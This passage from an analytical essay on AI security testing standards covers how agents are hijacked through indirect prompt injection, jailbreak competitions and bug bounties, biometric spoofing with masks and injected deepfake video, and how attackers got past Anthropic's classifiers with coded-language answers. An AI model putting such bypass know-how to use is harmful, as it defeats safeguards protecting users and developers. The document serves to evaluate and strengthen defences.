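where x is a test photo, A is the set of attacks, a(x) is the photo after attack a, and f is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. Here the result is 50%. If the tester picked one attack and applied it to every photo, she would report 70%.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) similarly counts a case for agents as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds. It compares types of attack using the same number of attacks per case, because a type with 15 versions would otherwise have an unfair advantage over one with three.

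Carlini and colleagues provide a checklist, but warn that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and that some of the strongest defences they knew don't satisfy every item. A standard could therefore require the provider to explain how the tester dealt with each item, including any she skipped, instead of requiring that every item be satisfied.

### Fixed suites and human attackers

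A fixed suite is a set of attacks that everyone runs in the same way. AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the RobustBench ranking, is a well-known example for image classifiers. Two laboratories that run it on the same model should get nearly the same score, so buyers can compare models. But the suite doesn't adapt to each model, which is why an attack better suited to the model ranked second lowered that model's score by about two percentage points.

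For language models, the gap can be far larger. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that mark or repeat parts of the prompt to keep the model on its task. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Algorithms that need little compute find attacks on image models far better than any person could, but experts still routinely outperform algorithms at attacking language models. A fixed suite is therefore a reasonable first test for an image classifier, but passing one is very weak evidence that a chatbot is secure.

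But human testing is expensive, and its results depend on who takes part. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The researchers found families of attack that worked across several models with minimal changes. A single participant submitted every example of the largest family, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not taken part, the competition might have made several models look safer than they were.

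Successful attacks don't always work twice. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks on the same models, some failed, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. To check a report, a second laboratory therefore needs the recorded responses and the number of times each attack worked, since repeating each attack once isn't enough.

Testers can save successful human attacks and reuse them as a fixed suite, but the suite's value depends on which models the attacks were collected against. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the less resistant models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant. A suite of only those attacks would have given Opus a perfect score, although the contestants had broken it in 13 of 37 scenarios. The 44 attacks collected against Opus worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.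 A committee should build its suite from attacks that have beaten the most resistant models.

The test suite should also be replaced often. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends competitions partly because leading models increasingly resist known attacks. The organisers hope to repeat theirs every quarter. A provider could use the suite to check routine changes and pay for human testers before a release.

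### NIST's agent-hijacking test

In January 2025, NIST published an experiment that shows how much a result depends on the attack. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in AgentDojo, a public framework that simulates an office, travel booking, a messaging service and a bank. In each scenario, the agent encounters an indirect prompt injection while doing an ordinary task for a user, and it counts as hijacked if it carries out the attacker's task.

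The agent ran on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, then one of the most resistant models. Testers from NIST and UK AISI developed new attacks using a random selection of the office tasks, then tested them on office tasks they had set aside. This separation matters because an attack tailored to particular tasks might not work on others. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. If a standard had limited attack success to 15%, the same agent would have passed with the old attacks and failed with the new ones.

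CAISI also looked at five attacker tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. The success rate and the harm both varied widely between tasks, so an average could obscure a serious weakness among several trivial ones.

In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, whose results came out in March 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants broke every model at least once, and they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so there was little sign that contestants were running out of ideas. These figures are now out of date, and Anthropic has long since replaced Claude Opus 4.5.

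The fall from 81% to single figures doesn't measure how much safer agents became, because NIST reported the success of its best attack, while the competition counted every attempt, including beginners'. An attack in the competition usually also had to leave no trace in the agent's reply to the user. But contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attacks, which real attackers rarely can. Dziemian and colleagues warn against using the rates to measure security in real use.

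### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get a private file out of the email agent, and none succeeds. If attempts are independent and each has a probability p of success, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1%, that is about 5%, so the provider can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. When no attempts succeed, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. When some do, the limit is higher than the measured rate. If 12 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the measured rate is 1.2%, but the 95% limit is about 1.9%.

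At the 1% limit, an attacker who sends 100 emails would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that this chance is no more than 5%, the provider would need testers to make about 5,840 attempts without a success.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is closer to true for some systems than for others. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), attempts on one small open model were close to independent. The estimated chance that at least one injection worked was 99.6% after ten attempts, or 93.6% if the attacker sent the same prompt each time. But for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, Anthropic reported a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt and 63% after a hundred, when independent attempts would have given 99%. In NIST's test, the rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% after 25, when independence would imply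 near certainty. Such gaps can arise when an average combines tasks on which attacks nearly always succeed with tasks on which they nearly always fail, because repetition adds little to the success rate on either.

The provider can avoid this problem by treating the whole attack budget as one trial. For the email agent, a trial would be a campaign of 100 emails by one tester, who can learn from each failure. If 59 independent campaigns all fail, the provider can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such campaigns would succeed. That takes 5,900 emails, hardly more than the earlier calculation required, and the emails within a campaign no longer have to be independent. The campaigns still have to be independent of each other, so they should come from testers who work separately.

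A large test may contain much less information than it seems to if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of 30 ideas, each reworded ten times, and all ten versions of an idea succeed or fail together. The testers have made only 30 independent attempts, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 9.5%.

Even if the attempts are perfectly independent, the limit applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as the ones tested, and an attacker deliberately looks for what the testers missed. If all 300 attempts used the text of an email and the agent obeys instructions in calendar invitations, an attacker who sends an invitation could succeed every time. Testing another 10,000 emails would lower the calculated limit without revealing the problem. Random trials are also a poor way to find rare weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials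 have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs one time in a billion, whereas an attacker may be able to search for it directly.

A provider can also get a clean result by luck. If attacks succeed 1% of the time, about one in 20 tests of 300 attempts each will show no successes. A provider that ran the test ten times and submitted only its best result would have about a 40% chance of submitting a clean one. A standard should therefore require providers to register each test with the assessor before starting it and to report every result.

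### What the European documents require

Section 5.2.5 of ETSI EN 304 223 covers testing. It requires developers to have their releases tested and operators to test a system before deploying it, with the developers' support. The remaining provisions are recommendations. Testers should be independent (5.2.5-2.1), and developers should share their findings with operators (5.2.5-3). Developers should also check whether outputs let anyone reverse-engineer hidden parts of the model or its training data (5.2.5-4) or gain unintended influence over the system (5.2.5-4.1).

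These provisions specify no attacker, number of attempts or pass mark. Taken alone, they would allow a developer to release a system even if every attack in testing succeeded. The general duty to withstand attacks should prevent that, but it is just as vague.

The standard should require independent testing, at least where a successful attack could cause serious harm, because designers' own tests have often missed attacks that outsiders later found. There is a reasonable case for only recommending it, since skilled testers are scarce and expensive and the standard also covers small companies with harmless products. For those companies, a fair compromise would be to use a tester from within the company who did not help build the defence.

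Clause 11 of CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 is more systematic. It begins with general requirements, the points in the life cycle that trigger testing, and the types of test. It then has headings for poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, and exploitation of the model or algorithm. The part on adversarial testing covers how to choose relevant attacks, how to design and run tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. The last two headings are "Composite and red-team testing" and "Acceptance criteria".

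This structure has room for most of the procedure that Carlini and colleagues recommend. The separate heading for the attacker's knowledge is particularly useful because it makes that assumption harder for a provider to omit. But the whole clause is less than four pages long, and the acceptance criteria take up less than one page.

### Numbers or judgement

The "objective criteria" that CEN-CENELEC promise will mean little unless two competent assessors with the same evidence would usually reach the same verdict. They could agree on a criterion such as fewer than 5% of 100-email campaigns succeeding, but could easily disagree about whether a system's resilience was "appropriate". Less than a page of text is unlikely to contain suitable thresholds for everything from exam marking to border control, so providers will probably have to set their own.

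Principle 3 of the draft, which allows justified alternative measures, makes the promise harder to keep. It is compatible with objective criteria if the alternatives have to pass the same test. A provider could replace one filter with another, and an assessor could still compare the success rate with the limit. But if a provider could also argue that expert testing wasn't reasonably attainable and run a fixed suite instead, products would no longer be judged by the same criterion. CEN-CENELEC should state in clause 11 that principle 3 doesn't apply to the attacker, the attack budget or the pass mark.

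With numerical limits, providers know what they have to achieve, customers can compare products, and nobody can lower the standard after seeing a bad result. These limits are easiest to use where testers already measure errors in an agreed way, as with biometric systems.

For language models, however, whether a system meets a given limit can depend on the test. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 0.5% per attempt in the competition but 4.7% in Anthropic's figures for coding environments, so the model would have met a 1% limit only in the competition. The scoring can matter as much as the attacker. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two judges scored the same 14,560 runs of an agent. Their rates for fully successful attacks were close (5.6% and 5.3%), but including partial successes raised them to 7.6% and 12.6%, so the agent would have met a 10% limit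 under only one of the judges.

A single number also doesn't account for differences in harm. A shop might tolerate a chatbot that wrongly gives away a €5 voucher in one attack campaign out of ten, but nobody should accept that rate for an agent that can send out medical records.

UK AISI leaves more to judgement. It recommends that developers combine their evidence with a plan for regular reassessment, argue that both are sufficient, and share the argument with third parties for review. It has also published an example of such an argument, described in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. This approach can take account of harm and circumstances, but the developer writes the case for its own product. If the developer calls a 4% attack success rate acceptable, a reviewer who finds it too high has little to cite in response.

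I think a standard should specify the test method and set default limits on how often attacks may succeed, but let providers argue for different limits. The method would cover the tester's knowledge, the minimum attack budget, the confidence level and how to score partial success. Each level of harm would have its own default limit, such as 5% of campaigns for leaking a private file and 20% for sending a harmless message. A provider could propose another limit only before testing, with reasons that the assessor accepts and customers can read. The defaults would be somewhat arbitrary at first, and the committee would have to revise them as testers improved, but providers would at least have to explain why they wanted to accept more risk.

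The pass mark also needs a minimum score on ordinary tasks, because an agent that ignored every email would resist all these attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives both measures for a chatbot test, in which the model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. For the email agent, the provider could report how many ordinary tasks it completes with the defences switched on, using the same version and settings as in the attack test. Otherwise the provider could pass the attack test with strict settings and the ordinary-task test with loose ones, then sell a product that would fail one of them.

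## Classifiers and biometric systems

A face-verification gate either opens or stays shut, and a laboratory tester knows which is correct because she knows who is in front of the camera. She rarely has to decide whether an attack partly succeeded, as she might with a chatbot. Standards committees can therefore write much more precise requirements for such systems, and in biometrics they have.

In biometrics, holding a printed photo, a mask or a fake finger up to a sensor is called a presentation attack. ISO/IEC 30107-3, whose second edition came out in January 2023, sets out how to test defences against these attacks and report the results.

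### How laboratories count errors

An attack instrument is the object an attacker shows the sensor. Laboratories group instruments into types, officially called "species", by how they are made. Printed photos of fifteen employees are one type, and silicone masks of the same employees are another.

For each type s, the laboratory calculates the attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER:

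APCER(s) = attacks of type s that the detector takes for genuine / all attacks of type s

The bona fide presentation classification error rate, or BPCER, covers the opposite mistake:

BPCER = genuine presentations that the detector takes for attacks / all genuine presentations

A laboratory has to report the APCER for each type separately, and the worst type determines the overall level of security, according to *ISO 30107*, an online guide to the standard. Suppose a laboratory tests the gate 100 times with each of five types:

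| Type of instrument | Attacks that fooled the detector |
|---|---|
| Printed photo | 0% |
| Photo on a phone screen | 0% |
| Photo with the eyes cut out | 2% |
| Paper mask | 1% |
| Silicone mask | 18% |

The mean is 4.2%, but the figure to report is 18%, because an intruder who has seen these results will buy a silicone mask. The mean is also easy to manipulate. If the laboratory added nine more types of attack that never worked, the mean would fall to 1.5%, but the gate would be as weak as before and the worst rate would still be 18%.

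The two error rates have to be reported together. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* explains that a system tuned to let fewer attacks through rejects more legitimate users.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 contains no pass mark. Its scope covers methods for assessing and reporting performance and a classification of known attacks, but excludes particular defences and the security of the whole system (ISO/IEC, 2023). A laboratory could follow the standard exactly and report that 18% of attacks succeeded, and the vendor could still advertise a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3. The "levels" that vendors often quote come from iBeta, a test laboratory, and VU Security calls attributing them to the standard the most repeated mistake in the industry. According to iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), the Level 2 test uses five types of attack instrument, with up to $300 of materials for each, and allows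 1% of attacks to succeed.

### FIDO's pass marks

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login technology, sets pass marks for certifying biometric systems. It certifies the biometric components of devices such as phones, as well as remote face checks, in which software compares a person's selfie with the photo on their identity card, for example when they open a bank account. The current rules are in version 4.1 of *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

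FIDO counts an attack as successful only if the whole system accepts it. A mask that looks alive but doesn't resemble the right employee would add to the APCER, but not to FIDO's figure, so a buyer can't compare the two rates directly. These are the main limits:

| | Device, levels 1 and 1+ | Device, levels 2 and 2+ | Remote face check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks accepted, for each type | 15% | 7% | 7% |
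| Attacks accepted, all types together | No limit | No limit | Under 4% |
| Genuine users rejected | Under 7% or 5% | Under 7% or 5% | Under 7% or 5% |
| Types of instrument tested | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The laboratory takes six attack types from FIDO's Level A and eight from its Level B, and tests them on 15 people. The vendor chooses one acceptance threshold and must use it in both the attack tests and the tests with genuine users.

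If a laboratory made ten attempts per person with each type, it would make 150 attempts per type and 2,100 altogether. The 7% limit for each type would allow ten successes per type, or 140 in total, but the 4% overall limit would allow only 83.

Chance also makes the limits stricter than they look. Suppose a device's true acceptance rate is 5% for every type of attack. With 150 attempts per type, it would have about an 86% chance of exceeding 7% on at least one of the 14 types. If its true rate were 2%, the chance would be below 1%. For this reason, FIDO expects vendors to aim well below the limits.

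Even so, an attacker with an independent 7% chance on each try would get through about 30% of the time within the five tries that FIDO's rules allow for remote face checks. A bank that uses a certified face check still needs other defences.

The limits used to be much weaker. A FIDO draft from January 2018 would have let one of six Level A attack types and one of four Level B types succeed almost half the time. FIDO moved to a 7% limit in 2020 and added the 15% level in 2021. A committee that doesn't yet know what products can achieve could also start with a generous limit and tighten it as results come in.

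FIDO also limits how often a system may accept a stranger who isn't trying to impersonate anyone, but warns that this rate gives no information about dedicated attacks. The document's summary table sets the limit at 1% for device levels 1 and 2 and 0.01% for levels 1+ and 2+, while its text sets it at 1% for levels 1 and 1+ and 0.01% for levels 2 and 2+. The table is probably right, because levels 1 and 2 require only 25 test subjects. They form 300 pairs, and even if the system never confused any of them, FIDO's formula would support a limit no lower than about 0.5%, so the test could not verify 0.01% at level 2.

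### Video that bypasses the camera

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the sensor. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a recorded or deepfake video into the software behind it. This hardly matters for a gate with a well-protected cable, but it matters more for a remote face check, which runs on a phone that the attacker owns.

Injection is also easier to repeat. Someone has to make and wear each silicone mask, whereas an attacker who can insert video can submit thousands of different faces. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics cite this as a reason for concern in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

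The European specification CEN/TS 18099 covers how to test defences against injection attacks. Biometric Update described it in July 2026 as the only one in operation. The specification distinguishes the method the attacker uses to get a fake video into the system from the instrument, which is the video itself. Laboratories also check that legitimate users still get through. iProov (2026), a vendor that passed the test, reports that the limit on wrongly rejected users is 15% and that its own rate is 1.3%. The specification does not cover the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms. It also excludes masks and photos, so a remote face check needs a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3 as well.

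ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC 25456, an international standard based on the European one. ISO listed it as a working draft whose comment period had closed. A sponsored post on Biometric Update, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), gives 2027 as the planned publication date. The standard will probably grade attacks by complexity. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 26655* lists a proposed standard for testing deepfake detection in biometric systems.

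The group working on ISO/IEC 25456 includes biometric experts and IT security experts, who measure security differently. In Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* (2025), a participant named Hughes says that biometric experts estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, while IT security experts ask, "did I get in or not?" A success rate makes sense for the fake videos, since some will look better than others. But an attacker who has a reliable way to insert video can reuse it, so a standard should count any such method the laboratory finds as a failure, or at least require the vendor to fix it before certification.

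FIDO's rules on injection are much weaker than its rules on masks. The vendor of a remote face check has to document its protections against injection, and the laboratory checks the documentation. FIDO says future drafts may include penetration testing, in which the laboratory would try to break in. Until then, a FIDO-certified product could still accept injected video.

### Why it worked, and what it misses

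Standards bodies could agree on these tests because the attacker has a narrow goal, to make the system accept him as someone else. The instruments the attacker uses are physical objects that a laboratory can buy or make, so another laboratory can repeat the test fairly closely.

FIDO also accepts results only from laboratories it has accredited. When a vendor supplies its system as software, the laboratory must have exclusive access to it during the test, and the vendor may not keep the test images, which it could otherwise use to train its next detector.

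Defences against presentation attacks seem to work well. In Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* (2026), Allgrove, speaking for the test laboratory Ingenium, calls them fairly mature and effective. But Ingenium sells tests for injection attacks, so it benefits if customers worry about those instead.

The main weakness is that the worst rate in a test covers only the instruments the testers thought to try. FIDO didn't add deepfake video to its presentation attacks until August 2023, so a face system certified before then could have passed without being tested against it. FIDO's tests also concentrate on attacks that need little expertise. Spectacles printed with a pattern that exploits a particular neural network would take more skill to make, and a detector that stops all 14 types of instrument could still fail against the spectacles.

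Setting a budget for the attacker, such as iBeta's $300, is better than using a list alone because it allows instruments that nobody has named yet. A standard could also reserve two of the 14 places for instruments that the laboratory designs after studying the product. Results for those two would be harder to compare between products, since one laboratory may have better mask makers than another. The other 12 would still allow a fair comparison, and the vendor could no longer prepare for the whole test.

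### Cars and medical devices

Makers of cars and medical devices face a wider range of attackers, and the standards for these products rely more on documentation than on a pass mark.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, covers safety and AI in road vehicles. It deals mainly with harm that involves no attacker, such as harm from a vision model's poor output or a failed chip. For deliberate attacks, manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's cybersecurity engineering standard. The attacker might be a thief who can reach the car's wiring or a remote hacker. The manufacturer has to work out how each could attack, how feasible the attack is and how much harm it would do, and then decide how to treat the risk. The evidence consists of this analysis, test reports and a reasoned argument that the vehicle is safe and secure enough.

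An altered stop sign doesn't fit clearly into this division. The safety engineers could consider it a cybersecurity problem because somebody altered the sign on purpose, while the cybersecurity engineers could disagree because nobody touched the car's electronics. A manufacturer should therefore make one team responsible for attacks through the physical world and give that team a limit on how often altered signs may fool the car. The two standards let the manufacturer choose this limit.

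The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) cybersecurity guidance, which isn't binding, advises makers of medical devices to treat hospital networks as hostile and to assume that an adversary can alter, drop or replay any message. It also recommends a threat model and penetration testing. The test report should state how independent and expert the testers were, what they tested, for how long and by what methods. Since March 2023, US law has required makers of internet-capable medical devices to submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. The FDA's separate draft guidance on devices that use AI, issued in January 2025, lists data poisoning, evasion and model theft as threats.

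A model's robustness score can be irrelevant against the attacker the FDA describes, who controls the network. If a classifier looks for tumours in X-rays, this attacker can replace the whole image with a healthy patient's instead of altering a few pixels. The classifier would then correctly find no tumour in the image it received. Adversarial training would not help, but a digital signature on each image would let the device detect the swap.

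FIDO can set numerical limits because the products it certifies do nearly the same job. An insulin pump and an X-ray classifier have little in common, so a single success rate for both would be arbitrary. But regulators could set limits for groups of similar products. Without such limits, the FDA's reviewers have to judge each manufacturer's case separately.

### NIST's controls for predictive AI

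NIST is trying to adapt SP 800-53, an existing catalogue of security measures, to AI. The catalogue contains hundreds of controls for ordinary information systems, such as limiting access or keeping logs. Some controls leave details for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for weaknesses. NIST is adapting the catalogue through overlays, which are selections of controls tailored to a particular kind of system. NIST says organisations can use as much or as little of the overlays as they like.

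In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI as part of its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project. NIST starts from the attacks in its own taxonomy and matches them to controls. It then identifies the controls that an organisation should already have, assuming the system needs protection against moderate harm. Finally, it tailors the controls to a model that predicts from sensor data when machines will need repair and to one that screens job applicants' CVs.

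An attacker usually has to break in or bribe an employee to tamper with the sensor data, because it belongs to the organisation, whereas anyone can send a CV. One control under consideration would restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. This could work well for the machines, but an employer can hardly limit applications to people it already trusts, so it would have to rely on the approved formats.

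The outline contains 11 sample controls. One is least privilege, the rule that each user gets only the access needed for the job. NIST extends this rule to software, so that a training program, for example, would have its own identity and could reach only certain datasets. The vulnerability scanning control leaves a blank for when to scan, and NIST suggests scanning when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals based on risk. NIST adds only explanation to the other ten controls.

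The samples are weakest on evasion. NIST links four of them to it: analysing the impact of changes, modelling threats, setting quality metrics and reusing information about earlier threats. An organisation could do all four and still have a model that a small change to a CV would fool. The quality metrics come closest to a pass mark. NIST says that organisations aren't expected to deploy a model that misses its metrics, which can include resilience against known attacks, but each organisation sets its own. NIST describes the list as incomplete and proposes further controls, including penetration testing, provenance records and differential privacy.

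NIST planned to publish a full draft for comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October 2026, it changed "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in the project's name, following an executive order. On that date, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline, but no full draft. An employer that wants to protect its CV screener now can use the outline to choose controls, but must decide for itself how many manipulated CVs may get through.

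## Language models that answer users

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot usually wants a correct answer to a question that the developer trained it to refuse, unlike an applicant who manipulates a CV to make the employer's model err. The jailbreaker uses his own account and the ordinary chat window, and any harm comes from what he does with the text. Some people therefore doubt that a security standard should cover jailbreaks.

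### Whether a jailbreak is a security problem

One side sees jailbreaks as a matter of content policy. In this view, the user has only got round a rule about what the model may say, without breaking in or stealing anything. Developers set different rules, so one company's model will write violent fiction that another's refuses to write. If a security standard covered these rules, security engineers would have to judge what speech is acceptable, which isn't their job.

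The other side looks at what the user does. The user deliberately defeats a protective mechanism the developer built, often with tricks that would also hijack somebody else's agent. NIST's taxonomy lists jailbreaks among attacks carried out for misuse. UK AISI also uses the term "misuse", and evaluates "misuse safeguards", which are technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model.

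A standard could avoid much of the dispute by separating the policy question of what a model should withhold from the question of how hard that material should be to get. Tests of how hard it is to get are similar whether the model is withholding a recipe for nerve gas or a shop's discount codes. The standard could require the provider to list what its model will withhold, and require tests of whether users can get it anyway. A provider that promised very little would pass easily, so legislators would need to set a minimum list for the most dangerous material, such as help with weapons.

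The draft standard prEN 18282 only partly settles whether a jailbreak counts as direct prompt injection, which it defines as giving a system crafted instructions to influence its behaviour "contrary to its intended use". A jailbreak fits this definition if the provider has described the intended use narrowly. Getting a recruitment chatbot to write a threatening letter would clearly count, but a provider that sells an assistant "for writing any kind of text" could argue that the letter was within its intended use. The draft's definition of confidentiality attacks clearly covers extracting a system's hidden instructions, as well as its training data.

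The definition also gives providers no guidance on what to do. Clause 10.6, on generative models, lacks the five sub-clauses that CEN-CENELEC give each threat named in the AI Act, and the clause on testing has no heading for jailbreaks. This may matter less for the draft's main purpose, since many general chatbots aren't high-risk systems under the Act. But a provider that voluntarily applies the draft to such a chatbot will find little help with jailbreaks, the attack its users are most likely to try.

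ETSI defines an adversarial attack as a crafted input that causes "errors or unintended outcomes", which is broad enough to include a jailbreak. It also defines guardrails as rules that limit what a system may output, but mentions them only when recommending that developers describe them in their documentation. Only the general duty to withstand attacks requires guardrails to work.

### Four layers of protection

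Developers usually start by training the model to refuse certain requests. This works well against people who ask directly, but an attacker can disguise the request until it no longer resembles the ones in training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) tested a set of jailbreaks on a version of Anthropic's Claude that relied on such training alone, and 86% succeeded. The test excluded attacks that failed even against a model without safety training, so the figure describes strong attacks, not typical ones. Too much refusal training can also make the model reject legitimate requests, such as a pharmacist's ordinary question about overdoses.

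A second layer consists of classifiers, separate models that check the conversation. An input classifier reads the user's message, and an output classifier reads the answer, usually while the model is still writing it. The input classifier can miss a harmful purpose spread over several innocent-looking parts, and the output classifier can miss an answer in coded language. The software around the classifiers can also fail. In Anthropic's first large test, one participant seemed to have defeated the whole system, but the apparent success was due to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

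The provider can also monitor accounts. Someone searching for a jailbreak will normally set off the classifiers many times before succeeding, so the provider can investigate or suspend the account. Monitoring does little against someone who copies a finished jailbreak and needs only one attempt, or against someone who keeps opening new accounts. It may also flag a toxicologist who often asks about poisons. ETSI requires operators to log what users do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs.

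Finally, the provider can repair the system quickly after a successful attack, for example by retraining a classifier on it. This only helps with attacks the provider learns about, and it can't take back what the model has already told people. A hurried repair may also block one wording of the attack but not another. ETSI requires a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and security updates "where possible", but sets no deadline. A standard could set one for the most serious jailbreaks, and require the provider to rerun its saved attacks and its test of harmless requests after each repair.

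Layered defenses help most when the layers fail on different attacks. Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of prompts from their human testing with different layers switched on. With refusal training alone, 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding an input classifier lowered this to 2%, and adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. Two classifiers built from similar models and trained on the same data may share blind spots, so multiplying their separate attack success rates is not a reliable way to calculate the combined rate. A standard should require testing all the layers together.

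### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its defence, which it describes in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, written in ordinary language. In the paper's example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. A language model uses the list to write many harmless and harmful conversations, and software then translates them, rewords them and adds known jailbreak techniques. The developers use the resulting data to train one classifier for inputs and one for outputs. When a new danger appears, they can add it to the list and generate new training data.

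After every token, the output classifier gives a score that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, without waiting for a check at the end.

Anthropic first tested a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. Nobody succeeded, even though an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give to count as a success. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

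An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much more practical. It cut the success rate of about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it refused 0.38 percentage points more than Claude did without it, which was not a statistically significant increase. The refusals disproportionately affected people with questions about chemistry. With rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic, so a wider list of forbidden content seems to cause more refusals.

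For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of its safeguards meant to block help with chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had by the end, one using what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have, to tell them whether each answer was detailed enough. But the test may have missed some jailbreaks, because someone planning to use one has no reason to report it.

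The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the earlier contest aimed only at universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's reason is that a person without training needs help with nearly every step of making a weapon. Someone with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten answers only about 0.6% of the time. But that person might need help with only three steps and find the rest elsewhere, and would then get all three answers about 22% of the time. Willison's objection therefore seems right for a standard, which should require providers to report partial successes as well.

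### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past the old system by exploiting a gap: neither of its two classifiers compared the question with the answer. An answer in coded language may look harmless unless it is read with the question that set up the code. The team therefore replaced both classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together.

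This approach was more robust but cost 50% more. To save money, the final system uses two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the protected model's internal calculations whether the conversation is harmful. It adds almost no computation because the model has already done those calculations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores. The probe and the larger classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two ordinary classifiers do.

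Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They count a vulnerability as high-risk if it gets a system to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. In the table, a jailbreak counts as universal if it does this for all eight.

| System | Added computing cost (old system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Traffic refused |
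|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | None in the bounty programme | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | None | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its classifiers add about 1% to the cost of running the model, a large saving. It also claims an 87% drop in refusals, but this compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. In the newer comparison, the old system's rate was 0.073%, so the drop was about a third, and two of the other systems refused less than the final one. The probe on its own also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the other classifiers, so researchers may be affected more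 than the average suggests.

The evidence that the final system is also the most robust is weaker. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average. Even if the attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the exchange classifier's rate, that chance would be nearly 50%. The results do support the conclusion that the new system costs far less and that nobody has found it to be weaker.

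According to a footnote, nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A provider could truthfully have reported half a million attempts without a universal jailbreak and misled customers. The final system had 1,736 hours of testing through a similar programme, so its clean result has the same limitation. A standard should require at least one test by experts with their own tools.

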